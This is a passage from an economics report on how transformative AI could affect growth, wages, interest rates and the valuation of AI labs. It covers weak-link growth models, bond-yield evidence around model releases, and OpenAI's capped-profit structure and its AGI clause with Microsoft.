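The spending is so high because a single planner in GATE makes every investment decision for the benefit of all consumers and knows in advance that full automation is possible. Real labs keep only a small part of the value they create, and their investors aren't sure that AGI will work. Users of GATE can add both complications. By default, displaced workers move to other tasks instantly, but users can also prevent them from moving.

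GATE also makes automation too easy by placing no limit on training data and letting digital workers do physical jobs without robots. But it leaves out an effect that would speed up growth, because its AI never improves technology outside its own chips and software. In other models, this general research effect produces a singularity. Epoch AI recommends treating the results as a qualitative description of how the feedback loop works. GATE calculates output, consumption, investment and the fraction of tasks that AI can do, but not prices, wages, interest rates or company profits.

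### Weak links

Computers have improved enormously without an explosion in economic growth. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the growth economist Charles Jones, who notes that a desktop computer is now roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s. The American economy has kept growing at about 2% a year.

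Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, attribute this to weak links, the slow tasks that limit output however quickly the other tasks improve. The strength of the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Suppose the economy consists of two equally important tasks, done in amounts a and b, with σ = 0.5. Then

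Y = 1 ÷ (0.5/a + 0.5/b)

If a and b both start at 1, output is 1. Now AI takes over the first task and increases a, while people go on producing b = 1. In a competitive market, income divides as follows:

| Amount of the first task (a) | Output | First task's share of income | First task's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 33% | 0.44 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 9% | 0.17 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1% | 0.02 |
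| unlimited | 2.00 | 0% | 0 |

Output can at most double, as in the earlier case of unlimited researchers sharing a fixed number of chips. The price of the first task falls faster than its quantity rises, as with AI sales when demand is inelastic, so its suppliers end up with nothing.

Jones and Tonetti apply the same reasoning to actual shares of GDP. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, so infinite productivity in everything software does now would raise GDP by only about 2% if σ is 0.5. Infinite productivity in half of all paid work, which is worth a third of GDP, would raise GDP by 50% if σ is 0.5, and by less than 20% if σ is 0.3, the value they prefer.

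There is good evidence that σ has been below 1. Most studies of how easily capital replaces labor find values between 0.3 and 0.9, and Jones and Tonetti argue that substitution between individual tasks must be harder still. They also point out that the share of American business income paid for computers and related equipment fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, although computing power grew enormously. Aghion and colleagues show that if σ were 1, automating as few as half of all tasks in both production and research could be enough for a singularity.

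### How long a bottleneck lasts

The weak-link calculation assumes that people keep doing the second task at the old rate. If everyone who did the first task moves to the second, b doubles to 2, and output rises to 4 instead of 2. Moving workers matters much more when few human tasks remain. With σ = 0.3 and unlimited automation of 95% of tasks, Jones and Tonetti's formula, which keeps output of the other 5% fixed, gives 3.6 times the original output. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, which lets all workers move into the remaining 5%, gives 72 times. The actual increase depends on how many displaced workers can learn the remaining jobs, and how soon.

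A bottleneck also disappears once machines can do the task that causes it. In the two-task example, output has no limit once AI can do both. Erdil and Besiroglu note that the last tasks to be automated add far more to output than earlier ones. Suppose machines take over another 1% of the original tasks each year, with σ = 0.5, an unlimited supply of whatever machines can do, and workers who move freely:

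| Tasks still done by people | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2% |
| 50% | 4% |
| 10% | 23% |
| 5% | 56% |

Growth in this example stays below 5% for more than half a century, so past growth would have given little warning of the acceleration.

In practice, the supply of digital workers is limited at first. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million of them, fewer than the number of workers in the United States. But computing capacity is doubling every nine months, and at that rate the number would grow tenfold in two and a half years.

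Jones and Tonetti agree that growth explodes once the last weak links are gone, and they built a model to estimate when that might happen. In the model, research is automated along with production, so each advance makes the next one easier. They calibrated it to historical data. By their estimate, machines did 33% of the essential tasks in American business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, and machines improved at their tasks about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If AI continues that pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the old trend. In their fast case, machines everywhere improve as quickly as in the computer industry. Growth then approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

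These dates are much less certain than the reasoning behind them. The history of automation comes from asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, a measurement the authors call heroic. If the true rate of automation was half as high, the method's lower bound on how much faster machines improved than people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. The paper is also a preliminary draft. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes an earlier version in which output was only 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become visible some time after 2100.

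Growth may also exceed the fast case. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor argues that automation will come much sooner than Jones assumes, and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. The fast case extrapolates from the computer industry's past, when people did most of the research. If AI research is already speeding itself up, that past is a poor guide to how quickly machines will take over the remaining tasks.

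Some tasks may always need people, either because machines can't do them or because customers want a person. Jones and Tonetti give the examples of running a kindergarten class, playing professional sports and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. If such tasks are essential, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at them, perhaps 0.5% a year. Output could still rise a great deal before growth slows. In Erdil and Besiroglu's most pessimistic example, output rises eightfold even though people keep a quarter of all tasks and σ is one third. Growth would be explosive if that rise took eight years, but 11% a year if it took twenty.

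Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, questions whether the tasks left to people would hold back growth. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which growth requires, from supplementary work, which it doesn't. In his model, the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work, and people may keep some supplementary work because computing power is more useful elsewhere. For example, a theater could insist on human actors without slowing the construction of power stations.

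### Wages and capital's share of income

A task that limits output also raises the pay of the people who do it. In the two-task example, the income of workers doing the second task rises from 0.5 to nearly 2 as AI takes over the first. Their advantage disappears if displaced workers crowd into their jobs, or if AI learns to do the second task as well.

Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes the outcome as a race. Automation pulls wages down by leaving more workers for fewer tasks, while new capital pushes them up by making the remaining human tasks more valuable. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, simulate four versions of the race:

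| Scenario | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| Business as usual, with output growing about 2% a year | Rise roughly in line with the income from capital |
| Full automation within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Full automation within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| A burst of automation that then slows down | Collapse, then recover as capital accumulates |

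Wages can therefore collapse while people still do some of the work. As in the last scenario, the collapse can be temporary if automation slows enough for capital to catch up.

In Restrepo's model, a worker's pay approaches the value of the computing power that could do the same job. If that computing power costs $15,000 a year, no employer has to pay a person more. Cheaper chips would lower this limit, and a shortage of computing power would raise it. In either case, labor's share of income falls towards zero, because computing power keeps growing and the number of people does not. Once about 1% of the world's computing power could do everyone's work, wages make up about 1% of income.

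Whether the owners of capital receive nearly all income depends on how automation ends. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, capital's share rises to 100% if machines eventually do every task. If people always keep some essential tasks, it falls to zero, because machines make everything else so cheap. In between, where the human share of tasks shrinks forever without reaching zero, capital's share stays near 36%, about what it is today. Aghion and colleagues describe a similar case in which labor still earns about two thirds of income when machines do almost everything.

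If AI only continues past patterns, growth is nearly the same in all three cases for the next 75 years. At a discount rate of 10%, a dollar received 75 years from now is worth less than a tenth of a cent today, so an investor who expects that future has little reason to care which case is right. In the fast scenario, growth in the three cases diverges within a few decades, which could affect a valuation today.

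### What GDP would miss

Statisticians measure real growth by adding up quantities of different things, weighting each by its price. This becomes difficult when prices collapse. In the two-task example, when the first task's output rises tenfold, its price falls to one hundredth of the second's. At the old prices, total output has grown by 450%. At the new prices, it has grown by only 9%, because the abundant product now has very little weight. The formula gives a true gain of 82%. Statisticians can get close to this by updating their prices often, but if prices change faster than they collect them, the official figure could be badly wrong.

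New products have no earlier price to compare with. A drug for a previously untreatable disease adds only its sales to GDP, however much more patients would have paid for it, like the $20 contract draft in the earlier example.

So far, such errors have probably been small compared with explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that counting free online content would have added only 0.03 percentage points a year to American growth between 1995 and 2014. They think statistical agencies would notice an expansion of 30% a year. But Coey (2025) points out that slow GDP growth is compatible with radical change in large parts of the economy and much higher living standards. If the first task in the two-task example were medical diagnosis, raising its output from 10 to 100 would add just 9% to total output, but doctors and patients would see a much larger change.

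Most of the benefits that GDP leaves out don't bring companies revenue either. The drug company, for example, can't pay its investors dividends from money it never charged. GDP can therefore be a reasonable starting point for estimating how much customers will spend on AI, even if it is a poor measure of how much AI has changed the world.

### From total income to a company's income

Growth models can give an investor a range for total income and for the part that goes to capital. Starting from $120 trillion, ten years of growth at 2.5% bring world output to $154 trillion. If capital's share is 37%, its owners receive $57 trillion a year. Ten years of growth at 30%, with machines doing all the work, bring output to about $1,650 trillion, and nearly all of it goes to capital. (Discounting would reduce that advantage if interest rates rose with growth.)

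But capital in these models includes houses, farmland, power stations and chip factories as well as AI companies. If land or electricity becomes the scarce input, its owners can take much of the gain. Jones and Tonetti assume perfect competition, and GATE has no companies, so neither model includes the extra profit a lab might earn from having better AI than its rivals.

That profit could easily matter more than the growth rate. If AI labs together keep 1% of capital's income in the slow-growing world, they earn $570 billion a year. If competition leaves them only 0.01% in the fast-growing one, they earn $165 billion, although the world economy is more than ten times as large.

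## How fast growth and extinction risk change the discount rate

An analyst who raises the growth rate also has to reconsider the discount rate. World output would reach $154 trillion after ten years of 2.5% growth and $1,650 trillion after ten years of 30% growth. Discounted at 10% a year, those amounts are worth $59 trillion and about $640 trillion today, which makes the fast-growing world look eleven times as valuable. But investors ask for returns like 10% in an economy that grows by a few percent a year. People who expected to be almost 14 times as rich in ten years would have little reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer them far higher returns.

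### The interest-rate rule

Economists usually start from a formula named after Frank Ramsey:

real interest rate = ρ + γg + δ

Here ρ (rho) is impatience, g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and δ (delta) is the yearly chance of human extinction. In the previous section, δ stood for the wear on capital. γ (gamma) measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If a person's consumption rises by 1%, another dollar becomes worth about γ% less to them.

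Suppose someone considers lending $100 for a year. With ρ at 1%, the lender wants $101 back for impatience alone. If the lender expects to consume 3% more next year, and γ is 2, a dollar will be worth about 6% less to them then, so they want another $6. A 1% chance that nobody will be alive to collect adds another $1. The lender therefore asks for 8%. At any lower rate, people would want to borrow more than others would lend, and the rate would rise until borrowing matched lending.

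With γ at 1, an increase in growth from 2% to 30% raises the real interest rate from 3% to 31%. A high chance of extinction would also raise it, because people have less reason to save for a future they may not live to see. A high long-term rate could therefore reflect expectations of either fast growth or likely extinction.

### A claim on the whole economy

Imagine a share that pays its owner a fixed fraction of everything the world consumes, for ever. The constant-growth formula divides next year's payout by r − g. Putting ρ + γg in place of r, with δ at zero, gives

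price = next year's payout ÷ (ρ + (γ − 1)g)

With ρ at 1%:

| γ | Growth g | Real interest rate | Price as a multiple of next year's payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3% | 7% | 25 |
| 2 | 30% | 61% | 3.2 |
| 1 | 3% | 4% | 100 |
| 1 | 30% | 31% | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1% | 1.5% | 200 |
| 0.5 | 30% | 16% | no finite value |

(The rule is only approximate when growth is fast. Exact yearly compounding gives a rate of 71% in the second row, and a multiple of 2.5.)

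Faster growth makes future payouts larger, but it also makes each future dollar less valuable to the people who receive it. With γ at 1, the two effects cancel. In the fast-growing world of the opening example, output is 13.8 times as large after ten years and each dollar is worth 1/13.8 as much, so that year's output is worth $109 trillion today, exactly as in the slow-growing world. With γ at 2, the same year's output is worth $85 trillion today if growth is slow and only $8 trillion if it is fast. An AI lab whose profit only kept pace with the economy would be worth less in the fast world by the same proportion. To be worth as much as in the slow world, it would need to earn about eleven times as large a share of output.

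Extinction risk adds its yearly probability, δ, to the denominator. A yearly risk of 1% halves the multiple of 100 to 50, but barely changes the multiple of 3.2, because that price depends mostly on the next few years. A discount rate taken from bond prices may already allow for extinction. If so, also including extinction in the probability that the share still pays would count it twice.

David Durand described the puzzle of infinite valuations in 1957 in *Growth Stocks and the Petersburg Paradox*. In the Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $1 if that happens on the first toss, and it doubles with each additional toss needed. Every possible toss adds 50 cents to the expected prize, so the expected prize is infinite, yet nobody would pay a fortune to play. Durand showed that a growth stock's value is infinite in the same way if its dividends keep growing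 at least as fast as the discount rate. Two centuries of argument had produced no agreed solution to the game, and he saw little hope of a satisfactory one for growth stocks.

Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 answer to the game was that an extra dollar matters less to someone who is already rich. The term γg applies the same idea to the discount rate. It keeps the price finite whenever γ is at least 1 and people are at all impatient. With γ at 0.5, extra dollars lose value too slowly, so the price is finite only while growth stays below 2%.

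One recent model of AI closely resembles a Petersburg game. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) infer from the investment plans of five large technology companies that AI has made its own sector about 2.7 times as productive. They then assume two years, each with a 50% chance of another jump of the same size. Each such year multiplies expected productivity by 1.85, so if the chance stayed at 50% every year forever, an AI company would have a finite value only at a discount rate above 85%. Wachter and Wachter instead lower the yearly chance to about 4% after those two years, which reduces the threshold to about 7%.

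Whether rapid growth raises or lowers share prices in general therefore depends on γ, and the evidence on its value is inconclusive. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) gives a usual range equivalent to 0.5 to 5 and cites a study of mortgage borrowers that implies 10. It notes that macroeconomists tend to choose values above 1 and finance scholars values below 1.

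The effect of a change in interest rates on shares also depends on its cause. Gormsen and Lazarus (2025), in *Equity Duration and Interest Rates*, divide changes in long-run real rates into those due to expected growth, uncertainty and pure discounting. Only changes due to pure discounting pass one for one into the return on shares. If rates rise because people expect growth, shareholders can also expect larger payouts to compensate them, but not if rates rise because people have become more impatient.

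### What long-term rates implied about AI

In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used the rule to infer investors' expectations about AI from interest rates. If investors expected transformative AI within the life of a long-term bond, they would demand a high real rate on it, whether they expected AI to make them much richer or to cause extinction. But real rates were low. The US 30-year rate averaged 0.7% in 2022 and ended the year at 1.6%, and in autumn 2021 Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at −2.4%. They concluded that either transformative AI was decades away or investors were badly wrong and anyone who knew better could profit. They estimated that if investors were wrong, there was at least $1 trillion to be made in US government bonds alone.

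They had several reasons for forecasting from bonds rather than shares. Extinction would make shares worthless while growth might raise their value, so expectations of the two could cancel out in share prices. The lab that succeeds might be privately held or keep little of the profit. Higher interest rates could also lower share prices even if profits rose sharply. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) made a similar argument from interest rates, and also proposed comparing companies that AGI would replace with companies whose products it would need.

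The argument requires growth expectations to move interest rates. In their November 2023 draft, Chow and colleagues tested this with forecasts of ten-year growth and inflation from 89 countries. They measured real rates using yields on inflation-linked bonds and, separately, yields on ordinary bonds minus forecast inflation, and subtracted an estimate of default risk from both. Where forecasters expected one percentage point more growth, the real rate was about 0.6 points higher as measured by inflation-linked bonds and 0.2 points higher as measured by ordinary bonds. They put more trust in comparisons of changes over time, in which an extra point of expected growth went with an average rise of 0.53 points in the real rate.

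The relationship exists but is loose. Differences in expected growth explained about a quarter of the variation in inflation-linked rates and only 1% on the other measure. If the 0.53 held far outside the range of the data, 30% growth would still raise real rates by about 15 percentage points. But 0.53 is hard to accept as the true γ, because with ρ at 1%, a claim on an economy growing 2% a year would then cost over 1,600 times its payout. Errors in measuring growth expectations probably push the estimate down.

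Evidence on extinction risk is even more indirect, because nobody has a record of how the risk has changed. Chow and colleagues rely on studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These results support the idea that people invest less in a future they may not see, but they don't support any particular effect on interest rates.

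*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised 2026) describes a later version of the paper, from June 2026, which again finds that medium-term real rates are higher in countries with higher expected growth and higher subsequent growth. Earlier studies had found a weak or even negative relationship, but many of them used short-term rates or cruder estimates of expected inflation.

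### How much a probability of AGI would raise rates

The jump from 3% to 31% assumes that investors are certain of explosive growth. If they only think it possible, the effect is much smaller. At 3%, a promise of $100 in 30 years sells for $41 today. Now suppose investors see a 50% chance that by then people will be extinct, or so rich that another $100 hardly matters to them. The promise is worth half as much, $20.60, and a buyer at that price earns 5.4% a year. The same calculation for other probabilities gives:

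| Chance that the payment will be worthless | 10-year real rate | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 4.1% | 3.4% |
| 25% | 6.0% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 10.4% | 5.4% |
| 90% | 29.7% | 11.2% |

These are upper limits when the cause is growth, because a dollar is still worth something to a rich person. A 10% chance of a transformed world within 30 years would therefore raise the 30-year rate by at most 0.4 points, which is easy to miss among the other things that move interest rates. Ten-year bond rates are more informative, because a 50% chance of AGI-driven abundance well before the tenth year would have an effect on them that is hard to miss.

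This supports a narrow version of the 2023 conclusion. Low rates were good evidence that investors did not expect explosive growth or extinction within about ten years, but weak evidence about the 2040s.

### Why growth might not raise interest rates

Marginal Revolution's short post *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI makes some goods abundant and leaves others scarce, there is no longer a single real interest rate. Suppose people spend half their money on goods AI can make and half on housing. Over 30 years, the AI-made goods become 100 times as plentiful while the amount of housing stays the same. With γ at 1 and ρ at 1%, a loan repaid in AI-made goods would carry a rate of 17.8%, because those goods will be worth so little, while a loan repaid in housing would carry 1%. A bond linked to the price of both together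 would carry about 9%.

So changing prices weaken the effect on inflation-linked bonds but do not remove it, unless nearly everything people want more of stays scarce. New products could weaken it more. Chow and colleagues cite work by Philip Trammell in which a steady supply of new goods keeps an extra dollar as valuable as ever, however rich people become. If the best medicines of 2050 do not exist yet, people have a reason to save for them. An extra dollar also stays valuable if people care only about consuming more than their neighbors, since growth that lifts everyone leaves them no more satisfied. Chow and colleagues accept that growth would not raise interest rates in either case, but reply that people do not care only about their relative position and that a risk of extinction would raise rates anyway.

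Unequal gains could have a larger effect. Suppose average consumption rises by 75% over 30 years, with γ at 2 and ρ at 1%. If everyone shares the gain equally, the 30-year real rate is 4.8%. If instead consumption triples for half the population and halves for the rest, and nobody knows in advance which group they will be in, the rate is −1.4%. People save in case they end up in the poorer half, where an extra dollar would be worth four times as much to them as it is now.

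Chow and colleagues gave two replies to this objection in 2023. First, asset prices reflect the preferences of the wealthy more than those of the poor, so if a small elite expects to become extremely rich, its reluctance to save will largely determine the interest rate. Second, the economy could hardly grow 30% a year without benefiting most people.

The second reply looks weak because, as the previous section explained, wages can collapse while output soars. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has challenged the first reply. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) summarizes a model in which growth rises from 2% to 11% a year and the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. Andrews and Farboodi attribute the fall to AI shifting wealth towards people who own risky assets. The people whose saving determines the price of safe bonds may own few risky assets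 and may expect to lose their wages.

Maresca had earlier found an effect in the opposite direction. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that when AI replaces all workers, households receive the income of the AI workers according to how much capital they own at that moment. Every household then tries to get ahead of the others beforehand. Lending money means holding less capital when the moment comes, so lenders demand a high rate:

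| How households share AI workers | One-year rate | 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 3.1% | 5.7–7.2% |
| In proportion to wealth | 9.9–16.3% | 12.2–12.5% |
| Strongly in favor of the richest | 10.9–18.5% | 13.3–15.4% |

The ranges come from two forecasts of when transformative AI arrives, one by Ajeya Cotra and one from the forecasting site Metaculus. All households in the model start out identical and save equally, so they all give up consumption without gaining on each other. They save about 80% of output at first, which Maresca admits is extreme. No real population saves that much, so the rates of 10% to 16% are best read as showing the direction of the effect. Because capital brings a claim on AI workers and bonds do not, investors in the model accept a lower ordinary return on capital than on bonds. The interest rate would therefore be too high a discount rate for any share that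 carried such a claim.

Uncertainty lowers safe rates even when everyone shares the same fate, through what economists call precautionary saving. If growth varies randomly around its average, the rule loses a term:

real interest rate = ρ + γg + δ − ½γ² × variance of growth

The last term is small for yearly fluctuations. If γ is 2 and growth typically differs from its average by 7 percentage points, the term lowers the rate by about 1 point. Uncertainty about whether a boom will happen matters much more. In Wachter and Wachter's model, expected long-run growth is about 7% a year, but the safe rate rises by only half a point, because savers give most weight to futures in which the booms never happen. Chow and colleagues had already conceded that a risky enough change could lower rates, but they reply that investors who were nearly sure of rapid growth would still demand high ones. That is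 right, but it applies to fewer investors.

Finally, bond investors may not be thinking about AGI. Chow and colleagues point out that bond prices would still reflect it if professional traders were thinking about it, even if ordinary savers were not. A trader who foresaw higher rates could sell long-term bonds short and profit well before AGI arrived. If the 30-year real rate rose by one percentage point, a bond with a single payment in 30 years would lose about a quarter of its value. But the trader profits only after other investors change their minds, and a trader who correctly predicts extinction makes nothing if it happens before they do.

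In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin cites a fall in share prices in February 2026 as evidence that markets look far ahead. Prices fell after an essay imagining mass white-collar unemployment in 2028 spread widely. If the essay caused the fall, that is also evidence that investors had not thought through such a scenario, since the essay contained no new facts.

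### Bond yields around model releases

To look for a direct reaction to AI news, Andrews and Farboodi tracked the yields on US government bonds (the returns that buyers earn at the current price) around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They covered the 30 trading days before and after each date. Yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities, whereas under the simple rule news of faster growth or greater danger should have raised them. The fall usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, when some outsiders already had access to the model, and lasted about six weeks.

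Many other things moved bond prices in those years, so Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis 5,000 times with release dates drawn at random. After correcting for the number of bonds tested, chance would produce such large movements about 4% of the time in a window of 15 days either side of a release, and 13% of the time in a window of 30 days. The result is clearer for the 17 releases around which Metaculus forecasters brought forward their date for AGI, where the figures are 0.7% and 4%. Yields moved little around the other 13 releases. Leaving out any one release changes the result only slightly, but leaving out certain groups of two or three makes it statistically insignificant.

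The finding has held through several revisions of the paper. It first appeared in July 2025 in an earlier version, *Pricing Transformative AI*, and Andrews and Farboodi's September 2025 version reported that yields fell around releases in 2023 and 2024. Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) extends the work and, according to Andrews and Farboodi, finds that yields fall around releases of closed models but rise around releases of open-weight ones. Björkegren also calls the size of the original effect a puzzle. Together, the 2023 and 2024 releases would have lowered long-term yields by 1.5 percentage points, when the average yield was about 4.25%.

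The simplest interpretation is hard to believe. In a model where everyone's consumption moves with the economy's and γ is 2, each release would have reduced either expected consumption growth by 0.049 points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to 2.9 points, so investors would have to have started with a yearly chance of at least 2.9%. But the 30-year real rate was only 1.6% at the end of 2022, which under the simple rule leaves no room for impatience or growth.

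Andrews and Farboodi also found evidence that extreme outcomes were not the only cause. Ordinary and inflation-linked bonds would both become worthless after extinction, so a change in that risk alone should not change their relative price. Around the releases, ordinary long-term bonds rose in price relative to inflation-linked ones.

Three other explanations for lower yields don't require investors to expect slower growth. The gains from AI may be unequal, as in Maresca's 2026 model. AI may also enrich people who already save much of their income, which would increase the supply of savings. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron propose that faster growth would bring the US government more tax revenue and make its bonds safer, so good AI news should lower their yields. If so, the cost of insuring against an American default should have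 fallen too, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in it.

The study casts doubt on the assumption that every step towards AGI will raise the safe interest rate, and therefore on the simple use of bond yields to measure how close investors think AGI is. It does not show that AGI would bring low rates, because investors were reacting to modest news while the economy grew at an ordinary pace.

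### Real rates in 2026

At the end of March 2026, the US 30-year real rate was 2.75%, which Halperin described as the highest in 20 or 25 years but within the historical range. Halperin still saw no sign that investors expected growth of at least 10% a year in the near future, and doubted that anyone could tell from interest rates whether they expected 5%.

The rate could include some expectation of AGI. If it would have been 2% without AI, the extra 0.75 points would correspond to about a 20% chance that a payment in 30 years will be worthless. But nobody knows what the rate would have been, and the rise of 3 to 4 points since the pandemic has more ordinary explanations. Central banks raised interest rates to fight inflation. Halperin also mentions heavy borrowing by companies building data centers, including a Meta bond issue of about $27 billion. This borrowing for AI pushes rates up,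 but companies would do it if they expected good profits, even if nobody expected explosive growth.

Investors may also have become less sure that governments will repay them in full. *Sovereign default and the decline in interest rates* (Miller, Paron and Wachter, 2025) attributes much of the long pre-pandemic fall in government yields to declining inflation and default risk, and suggests that default risk may since have returned. Rates remain low across the G7 countries. The International Monetary Fund projects that their average ten-year real rate will be 1.3% in 2027–30, up from 0.8% in 2024, according to BNP Paribas. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, by the investment firm PIMCO, argues that AI may lower real rates over the next several years, as worried households save more and buy safe assets.

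### From the safe rate to the return on shares

The discount rate for a share is the safe rate plus a premium for risk, and the two need not move together. In Maresca's 2026 model the safe rate falls to nearly zero, but the premium rises from 6% to over 20%, so investors require a much higher return on shares than before. Wachter and Wachter find a premium about 3 points higher on top of their half-point rise in the safe rate. A valuer who saw calm bond markets and kept the old discount rate would be wrong in both models. (AI shares in particular might carry a smaller premium if they pay off when their owners have lost their jobs.)

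Damodaran used a discount rate of 9.74% for Anthropic, and adding Wachter and Wachter's 3.5 points raises it to about 13.2%. In the earlier reconstruction of his valuation, raising the rate only to 12% while keeping long-run growth at 4% cut the value of everything after 2036 from $1.1 trillion to $0.6 trillion. If the discount rate rises to 13.2% and long-run growth rises to 7%, the gap between them widens only from 5.7 to 6.2 points, and the terminal value falls from about 17 to 16 times cash flow. The company would still lose value, because a higher discount rate also reduces what the terminal value is worth today, but it would lose far less than if only the discount rate rose.

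The date of the transition also matters, because the same discount rate can't be used for every year when growth changes. Suppose growth is 3% for five years and 30% for the next five, with ρ at 1% and γ at 1. The safe rate is 4% in the first period and 31% in the second, and $100 due in ten years is worth $21 today. If the acceleration comes three years later, the same $100 is worth $43 today.

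## Whether shares and money would still be claims on the gains

Valuing a company by discounting its future cash assumes that its shareholders will receive that cash. For that to happen, the company must be entitled to keep its profit, its directors must at some point distribute it, courts must enforce the shareholders' claims, and the money must buy something worth having. Investors in ordinary companies rarely think about these conditions, but the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic did, and some of their doubts are written into contracts and share structures.

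### OpenAI's warning and the cap on returns

OpenAI's operating agreement advised investors to view their investments "in the spirit of a donation", because nobody could be sure what use money would have once AGI existed. It also said that the company might never make a profit and was free to spend all its cash on research.

Money could matter less after AGI for two reasons. First, AI might make most goods so cheap that people have little left to buy. A rich shareholder would still have an advantage, though a smaller one, because land, energy and other people's attention would still be scarce. Second, a government, or AI systems themselves, might allocate scarce things by some rule other than price, which could make a large fortune nearly useless. Ordinary inflation is less of a worry for shareholders because profits tend to rise with prices.

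The company also limited what investors could earn even if money kept its value. It capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment and expected lower caps in later rounds (OpenAI, 2019). Everything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit that controlled the company. Only directors without a financial stake could vote on payouts, and OpenAI was willing to merge with another organization that shared its values even if investors got nothing.

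Capping returns at 100 times the investment can remove most of the value of a bet on AGI. Suppose an investment has a 90% chance of returning nothing, a 9% chance of returning 20 times the money and a 1% chance of returning 1,000 times. The expected return is 11.8 times the investment without the cap and 2.8 times with it, so more than three quarters of the expected value goes to the nonprofit.

OpenAI later loosened the cap and then dropped it. The Economist reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would have taken it from 100 times to over 600 times within ten years. In May 2025 the chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that a cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many AGI companies. In October 2025 OpenAI restructured and replaced the capped interests with ordinary shares. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*,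 the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the company, Microsoft owns roughly 27%, and employees and other investors own the remaining 47%.

The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. The price would have to grow by about 16.6% a year, which would make the company worth over $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* points out that OpenAI has not published how many shares the warrant covers, so outsiders can't calculate how much of an extreme gain other shareholders would give up. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts the Foundation's equity at $140.2 billion at the end of 2025 and its rights to further shares, presumably the warrant, at $26.8 billion.

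Investors gained in the restructuring at the nonprofit's expense. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, argues that the nonprofit had previously held most of the rights to future profit. Transformer cites Mowshowitz's estimate that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with over half the shares. At the $500 billion valuation of the time, the difference between the 26% it received and 50% was worth $120 billion. The nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of OpenAI through a special share that lets it appoint the whole board. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, notes that it would keep that power even if it sold its entire stake.

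An investor in OpenAI today therefore has a better claim on extreme profits than the investors of 2019 had. But OpenAI changed the 2019 terms within seven years, before the extreme outcome they were written for had occurred, and a later change could hurt shareholders.

### The AGI clause in Microsoft's contract

OpenAI's first deal with Microsoft, in 2019, licensed only pre-AGI technology, so once OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would have no commercial rights to anything newer. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause through its later versions. According to The Information, a 2023 agreement defined AGI as systems able to generate the maximum profit due to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. Microsoft's rights then depended on whether systems could generate that profit instead of on a test of intelligence.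 Microsoft could still lose those rights before anyone received the $100 billion, because the systems only had to be able to generate it.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and that OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified one (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models would now last through 2032 and include models built after AGI. Transformer reports that the revenue share is roughly 20%, or about $10 billion a year on OpenAI's present annualized revenue of about $50 billion. How long those payments continue therefore depends partly on how the panel defines AGI, a term that experts define very differently.

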